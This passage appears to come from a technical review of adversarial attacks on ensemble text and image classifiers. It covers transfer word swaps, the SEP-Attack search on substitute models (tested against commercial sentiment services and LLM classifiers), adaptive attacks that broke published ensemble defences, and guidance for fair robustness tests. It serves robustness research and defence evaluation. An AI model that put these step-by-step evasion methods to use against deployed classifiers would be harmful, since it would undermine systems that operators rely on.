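| Swaps from six models | 0 | 69.0 | 33.0 | 87.7 | 58.3 |
| Swaps from word counts | 0 | 39.6 | 19.7 | 79.0 | 45.1 |
| PWWS | 98–178 | 69.1 | 33.2 | 92.0 | 78.5 |
| Genetic | 131–498 | 82.4 | 65.5 | 95.8 | 92.8 |

On AG News, a fixed list of word swaps did as well as PWWS, which queries each target model more than 170 times per text. On film reviews, swaps chosen by counting words in the training data fooled the average model on 79% of texts. One swap replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". In the training data, "brilliant" appeared in both positive and negative reviews but "brainy" apparently only in negative ones, so a classifier trained on this data tends to treat "brainy" as a sign of a negative review, whatever its architecture or tokeniser.

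All 63 models were trained on the same texts, as are the members of most ensembles in the literature. Training members on different texts might reduce their shared errors, but the study did not test this.

The swaps also worked on sentence pairs. Yuan and colleagues made a new list for SNLI and tested it on three models that had not been used to make it, including XLNet, a pretrained model about the size of BERT. The list succeeded 68.4% to 73.8% of the time, while TextFooler, using about 24 queries per pair, succeeded 67.7% to 75.8% of the time.

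A careful reader would reject some of the swaps. In examples that fooled all 63 models, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush" and "Nortel Networks" became "Nortel Web". One of the rules for film reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre", a harsher word. Part of the measured transfer therefore comes from texts that do not meet the definition of an adversarial text.

### SEP-Attack: searching on substitute models

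*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to editing each text individually. The attacker trains four substitute models, searches only on them and sends the victim only ten finished texts. The victims were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, and the substitutes for each were the other two plus RoBERTa and ALBERT.

The attacker doesn't know which substitute most resembles the victim, so the program tries several guesses. It generates random sets of weights for the four models and picks four sets that differ strongly from one another, using a determinant much as Pang and colleagues' diversity measure does. For each set w it scores a text X with correct label y by

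δ = Σ wₙ × ( Mₙ(X, y) − max over y′ ≠ y of Mₙ(X, y′) )

Mₙ(X, y) is substitute n's confidence in the label y, so δ is a weighted margin, and the program tries to make it as low as possible:

1. It deletes each word in turn to estimate its importance, then draws an order of replacement in which important words tend to come early.
2. It replaces words with the synonyms that lower δ most and deliberately goes past the permitted amount of change.
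3. It puts original words back, beginning with those whose return does least to restore the margin, until the text is within the limit.
4. It repeats this ten times for each set of weights, which produces 40 candidates.
5. It makes small further changes to each candidate and keeps the ten whose altered versions also have low margins.

The overshoot in step 2 makes up for errors in the importance ranking, because a word that turns out not to matter can be restored. Step 5 favours texts that do not depend on one exact wording, because they may also depend less on the quirks of the substitutes.

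The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The last two rows are BERT after adversarial training with HotFlip, an older white-box attack, and BERT with SHIELD.

| Victim | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.2 | 58.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |
| LSTM | 78.5 | 63.2 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| Convolutional | 75.9 | 63.7 | 82.9 | 98.8 |
| BERT, adversarial training | – | 33.3 | – | 85.4 |
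| BERT, SHIELD | – | 47.1 | – | 97.9 |

In the same tests, Yuan and colleagues' swap list fooled the undefended BERT on 22.4% to 42.7% of texts. Liu and colleagues also beat six attacks that query the victim model, but they capped those attacks at 100 queries. On a 215-word review, TextFooler would use all 100 before it finished ranking the words.

These rates are not comparable with the 39.6% and 19.0% in the 63-model study, where each text was tried once and had already fooled its source model. Here, an attack succeeds if any of the ten texts fools the victim. If the tries were independent, a success rate of 8.5% per text would be enough to reach 58.8% in ten. The ten texts are variants of one original, so the real rate per text is probably higher, but Liu and colleagues do not report it. They also measure performance only by success rate, so it is unclear how many of the edited texts kept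 their meaning.

The more elaborate steps add little. With random weights instead of the diverse ones, success against BERT on AG News was 57.3%, and without step 5 it was 58.4%. Most of the gain over earlier transfer attacks must come from the repeated search on several models and the ten tries. (On Yelp the ablation shows a larger benefit, but it lists 99.1% for the full method, where the main results have 93.0%.)

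Liu and colleagues' attack worked on commercial services even though they trained their substitute models without access to the companies' data. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba's sentiment service and 75.3% against Google's. It also worked on three general language models from 2024 or earlier used as classifiers (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), with success rates of 64.4% to 72.9% on Yelp and 32.3% to 41.6% on AG News.

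SHIELD reduced the attack's success rate on AG News by about 12 points and made almost no difference on IMDB. Its random weights can't interfere with a search that runs on other models, so its only remaining defence is the disagreement among its five heads. Adversarial training, which changes the model itself, worked better on both datasets, though the attack still succeeded on 85.4% of IMDB reviews.

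## Attacks designed against the ensemble itself

SEP-Attack fooled BERT with SHIELD on 47.1% of AG News items, although the attack was not designed with SHIELD in mind. An adaptive attacker builds the search around the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises asking what attack could defeat the defence and then trying it. According to the guide, tests without such attacks are of very limited use. Researchers have attacked a number of ensembles in this way and defeated most of them, but the best-documented cases are image classifiers.

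### Three combined defences for images

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They had full access to every model. For each test image x they used an optimiser to find a nearby image x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y)

The first part keeps the change small. J is a penalty that falls as the classifier F moves towards a wrong answer, and the constant c balances the two. They then compared how large a change each defence forced the attacker to make. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The tests used up to 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

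Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by a median filter. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two should complement each other. The system flags the image if the classifier's confidence values for any two versions differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who did not know about it. Warren He and colleagues ran their optimiser on the original and the smoothed copy together. Reducing the colours leaves no gradient to follow, so they left that copy out of the optimisation and only checked its result. The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the confidence values differed less, on average, across the three versions of an attacked image than across those of an ordinary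 photograph.

The specialists+1 ensemble has 21 classifiers for images of the ten digits. One is a generalist that covers all ten. Each digit also has two specialists, one covering the digits it is most often mistaken for and the other covering the rest. An attack that fools only some of the classifiers should split the vote, which the system can treat as suspicious. He et al. picked a random wrong digit for each image, then altered the image to reduce the combined loss of every classifier that could give that answer. All the resulting images received a unanimous vote for the wrong digit.

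Their last ensemble combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and flagged an image if any of them did. Two are networks trained on examples of attacks. The third, by Feinman and colleagues, measures how typical an image's hidden values are, much like the density detector for text. To attack all three at once, He and colleagues treated "adversarial" as one more label, with the score

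G(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max F(x)

Here D is the highest of the three detectors' scores, so it is positive whenever at least one detector flags the image, and max F is the classifier's highest logit. An ordinary attack that aims for any other wrong label then also evades all the detectors.

The table gives the average size of change that the attacks needed.

| Defence | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
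|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combinations did make the attacker's task harder than no defence at all, by about 60% for the detectors and 81% for the specialists. He and colleagues judged the changes still too small to matter. (Feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 needed less change than one of its own parts, probably because the optimiser does not always find the smallest change.)

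The detectors also shared weaknesses. Images made to evade one of the two trained detectors evaded the other 43% or 51% of the time, and they evaded the density detector more than 90% of the time. The density detector therefore added very little to the other two.

### How the accuracy of a diverse ensemble fell from 48% to 0%

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original papers had already included some adaptive attack.

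One of the thirteen defences was Adaptive Diversity Promoting, the regulariser by Pang and colleagues that spreads out the members' confidence in the wrong labels. In the original evaluation, the ensemble had 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under gradient attacks with ten steps, each a tenth of the largest permitted pixel change. Ten such steps can get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region only if they all go in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released model with the same limit on pixel changes, 0.01, and gradually improved the attack.

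| Attack | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Original, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of search added | 5% |
| That search repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The B&B search starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. None of these changes exploits how the members combine their answers. The ensemble's measured robustness came from stopping the attack too early.

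Two results in the original evaluation had made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. At one attack strength, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading model with adversarial training. A gradient attack that starts from the original image had also done better than a nearly identical one with a random start. The evaluation included many attacks, but several were close variants of one another, so when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

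Two other ensembles did no better. In one, each member learns a different two-way split of the ten classes, and the pattern of answers identifies the class, as in an error-correcting code. Tramèr and colleagues found that its code computed the final scores in a numerically unstable way, which made the gradients unreliable. After removing those operations and trying each wrong label five times, they cut accuracy from the reported 57% to under 5%. The other, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the members' confidence values instead of the vote, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. The original paper had reported 13.5% against attacks allowed to change the input three times as much.

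They do not conclude that diversity is worthless. Some version of these techniques may improve robustness, but a strong adaptive test is needed to support that claim.

More recently, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a model that combines its own intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. Accuracy fell from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. These figures are corrected because a bug in the first version of their report had allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's stated limit, so attacks need independent checking as much as defences do.

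### ATHENA and the argument for many weak defences

The ensembles that He and colleagues broke were mostly small, and a larger and more varied one might hold up better. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *ATHENA* with 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. Each member is a classifier trained on images altered in a different way, such as by rotating, shifting, compressing or removing noise.

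The ensemble did well against attackers who knew only the undefended model. Under one attack on CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen member made errors on 52.3% of the images, a model with adversarial training on 50.4% and the average of all 22 members on 34.6%. Larger ensembles also did better. Meng and colleagues drew random ensembles of 2 to 14 members, and the worst ensemble's error rate under one attack fell from 50% to 26% as the number of members grew. An attacker who trained a copy of the ensemble and used it to make adversarial images succeeded about a quarter less often than against an undefended model.

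Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew every member. Their program attacks one member at a time and adds up the changes until enough members are wrong. When the total change was limited to 5% of the image's size, the attack fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of images. With a limit of 27.5%, it succeeded on 71.8%, and the average image fooled 18 of the 22 members. They argue that these attacks are slow, at 34 seconds per image, and that the images are so distorted that people or a detector would notice.

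Neither argument is strong. The attack on each member was FGSM, which takes a single large step, and He and colleagues warn that it can fail where attacks with many steps succeed. The detector caught 89.8% of the attacked digits, but Meng and colleagues' attacker did not try to evade it. The detector was adapted from Feinman and colleagues' design, which nearly every image made to evade another detector had also evaded.

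Meng and colleagues also ran a second attack, which optimises one image against the average output of all the members the attacker knows, while randomly rotating it, shifting it and adding noise. On MNIST the best-informed attacker knew all 72 members. The more members the attacker knew, the more often the attack succeeded, without larger changes to the images. They report that ATHENA could still block such attacks, but acknowledge that an attacker could strengthen them by sampling more random alterations of more kinds, which would take a lot of computation.

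Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, tested the same kind of ensemble on MNIST with their own attacks. They separated the 14 alterations that can be reversed exactly, such as flips, shifts and rotations, from the 58 that cannot, such as compression. When an alteration is reversible, an attacker can compute a change to the altered image and map that change back to the original. They built an ensemble of the 14 members that use reversible alterations and attacked it with PGD, a multi-step gradient attack.

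| Images made on | Change relative to image size | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 99.70% |
| A model outside the ensemble | 0.61 | 33.24% |
| The member whose images transfer best | 0.61 | 16.74% |
| All 14 members together | at most 0.30 | 16.65% |

Attacking one well-chosen member was enough to defeat the vote. Combining the members' changes did as much damage with about half the distortion, which helps an attacker who has to avoid notice.

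Neither of these attacks is possible against the 58 irreversible members, because a program can't map the changes back. Liao and colleagues instead used images made on a model outside the ensemble, and accuracy was around 50%. Raising the number of irreversible members from 14 to 56 made hardly any difference. Meng and colleagues found that larger ensembles do better, but their random ensembles stopped at 14 members and the benefit may level off there, so the two findings don't conflict. Because the attack ignored the ensemble's members, the 50% figure doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who knows the ensemble.

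### Why shared failures are easy to find

The case for voting assumed that members fail independently. This can be roughly true of a text made to fool a single member. It stops being true when the attacker searches for a text that fools the combined output, because the attacker then keeps only a text on which the members fail together.

Even if an ensemble's members rarely make mistakes and do so independently, an attacker can still find texts that fool all of them. As a rough estimate, take an AG News item of 44 words with five acceptable substitutes for each word, and let the attacker change 13 words, the 30% limit in the 2021 benchmark. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to do this. Suppose each of five members mislabels one in a thousand of these versions, and their mistakes are independent. All five are then wrong on one version in 10¹⁵, or about 63,000 texts. A similarity check would remove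 many of these. If it removed 99.9%, about 63 would remain.

Random guessing would take around 10¹⁵ attempts to find a failure shared by every member, so the ensemble's protection depends on how much better a search can do, and a search that uses gradients can do far better. The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of the members' gradients, so attacking five members together takes about five times the computation of attacking one. Each new member therefore makes shared failures many times rarer while adding only its own share of computation to each search step. Regularisers such as the Gradient Alignment Loss try to make the members' gradients cancel out, which would slow the search. However, Tramèr and colleagues' results show that a model can easily be mistaken for robust when the search is only slow.

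### From pixels to words

No published result shows that text ensembles fail in the same way as image ensembles, so applying the image results to text is an inference.

The attacks that broke the image ensembles must be changed before they can run on a text ensemble. An image attacker can change every pixel by an invisible amount and follow the gradient for hundreds of steps. A text attacker must choose from a finite list of words, and a small step along the gradient of a word's vector usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Ensemble members with different tokenizers also don't share the same vectors.

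The extra distortion is also harder to hide in text. He and colleagues' three detectors forced the attacker to make changes about 60% larger, which were still invisible in a photograph. TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words in Jin and colleagues' AG News test. If an ensemble forced the same increase there, the attacker would have to change 35% of the words, which is over the benchmark's limit and probably obvious to a reader. On IMDB reviews, the increase would raise the share from 6.1% to 9.8%, just under the 10% limit for long texts. Even a modest gain from combining members might therefore be worth having on short texts. However, the 60% figure comes from images, and no one has measured the equivalent for words.

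It also helps the attacker that a search does not need gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only the model's scores or labels sometimes work better than gradient attacks when the defence is hard to differentiate, and TextFooler and BERT-Attack already work from scores. When researchers run TextFooler against a complete ensemble, it searches using the combined output. In this respect, standard tests of text ensembles are harder on the defence than Meng and colleagues' tests against attackers who knew only the undefended model. However, the standard tests do not give the attacker the members' separate scores, the weighting model or the detector, all of which an informed attacker could use. The transfer attacks on text also show that an attacker can use several members' scores to guide one word search, although the targets there were single models.

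Some text defences don't receive even the standard test. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) describes a defence that rewrites the input in several ways, such as paraphrasing or summarising, and votes over the results. In its tests on SST-2 and AG News, four standard attacks ran against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and the defence then processed the edited texts. An attacker who could query the whole system would reject any edit that a paraphrase undoes and keep searching for one that survives.

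### Moving the weights

Dynamic weighting gives an attacker another target. Suppose an ensemble of three members has to decide between two labels. The attacker has fooled one member, which now gives the correct label a confidence of 0.05, while the other two give it 0.9. With equal weights the average is

(0.05 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.62

and the ensemble is still right. If the weighting model gives the fooled member a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the result is

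0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.22

and the ensemble is wrong, although two of its three members are right and confident. A majority vote can't fail this way.

If the fooled member has weight w and the others share the rest, the combined confidence is 0.9 − 0.85w, which drops below 0.5 once w exceeds 0.47. The attacker therefore only has to raise w from one third to just over 0.47, not to 0.8.

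For small changes, the effect of an edit on the combined confidence is

Δp ≈ Σ wⱼ Δpⱼ + Σ pⱼ Δwⱼ

where pⱼ is member j's confidence in the correct label and wⱼ its weight. With fixed weights, the second sum is zero and the attacker has to change the members' answers. With dynamic weights, an edit that changes no member's answer can still lower the total by moving weight to a member that is already wrong. The weights always add up to 1, so this works only if the members disagree, which is exactly what a diverse ensemble tries to ensure.

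An obvious remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 0.45, the fooled member in the example could lower the combined confidence only to 0.52, and the label would hold. But the cap also stops a single correct member from overruling the others. If the attacker has fooled two members and only one still gives the correct label 0.9, that member needs a weight above 0.53 to save the decision, which the cap rules out. Dynamic weighting can therefore beat a vote only when the weighting model is harder to mislead than the members it judges.

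An attacker may be able to manipulate the weights an ensemble gives its members. SHIELD computes its weights from the heads' logits and the shared features, so an edit that misleads a head also changes the weights. ARDEL's random forest changes its weights only when a feature crosses a threshold, so most single-word edits probably leave them unchanged. That could hinder a greedy search, but a genetic algorithm keeps many candidates at once and would be more likely to find an edit that changes the weights. Chai and colleagues' warning about weights learned without attacks concerns training, but an attacker who deliberately targets the weights would be harder to defend against.

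Nobody seems to have tried this on text. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no adaptive test of a weighted text ensemble, though it could easily have missed one. Liu and colleagues come closest with their attack on SHIELD, but the weights in their search belong to the substitute models and are unrelated to SHIELD's.

### What a fair test requires

The attacker should target the whole system as one function, including any masking, the weighting model and the detector. For a weighted text ensemble, the search could score each candidate by its combined margin, with the weights recomputed for that candidate, and add a penalty if the detector flags it. The attacker should receive confidence values even if the finished product returns only labels, and should average over any random draws. Repeating the search with the weights frozen at their values for the original text would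 show how much of the damage comes from changes in the weights.

The score that guides an attack also has to match the ensemble's decision rule. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used a score that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. Against a majority vote of three models, for example, a search guided by average confidence may waste edits on the third model after fooling the other two.

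An attack's search needs to run until the ensemble's accuracy stops falling, and the original attacks on Pang and colleagues' ensemble stopped before that point. For text, this means raising the query limit in steps and reporting accuracy at each one, because accuracy at a single limit can't show whether more queries would lower it further.

Using several attacks helps only if they search differently. TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, the three attacks in the ARDEL paper, all depend on ranking the words first, so a defence that disrupts the ranking disrupts all three. A genetic algorithm and a transfer attack would be better additions than another greedy search. A text should count as robust only if it survives every attack. With BERT on AG News, ARDEL's accuracy is at least 82.7% under each of the three attacks separately. If those scores and the clean accuracy of 96.8% come from the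 same texts, the share that survives all three could be from about 55% to 83%, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same texts.

Two simple checks can expose a broken attack. An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the defence, and Tramèr and colleagues treat similar results from the two as a warning sign. An attack with no limit on its changes, which for text means it can replace any word with any other, should eventually always succeed. If accuracy stays well above zero even then, the search is failing, and the scores under tighter limits are weak evidence of robustness.

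An ensemble should be compared with its best single member, trained in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences combined with adversarial training were often less robust than adversarial training alone. For example, an image defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them scored 32% with adversarial training, while the same network scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used to train the model with the image defence was too weak to prepare it for a strong one. ARDEL also trains its members on attacks, but its paper does not compare the ensemble with those members individually.
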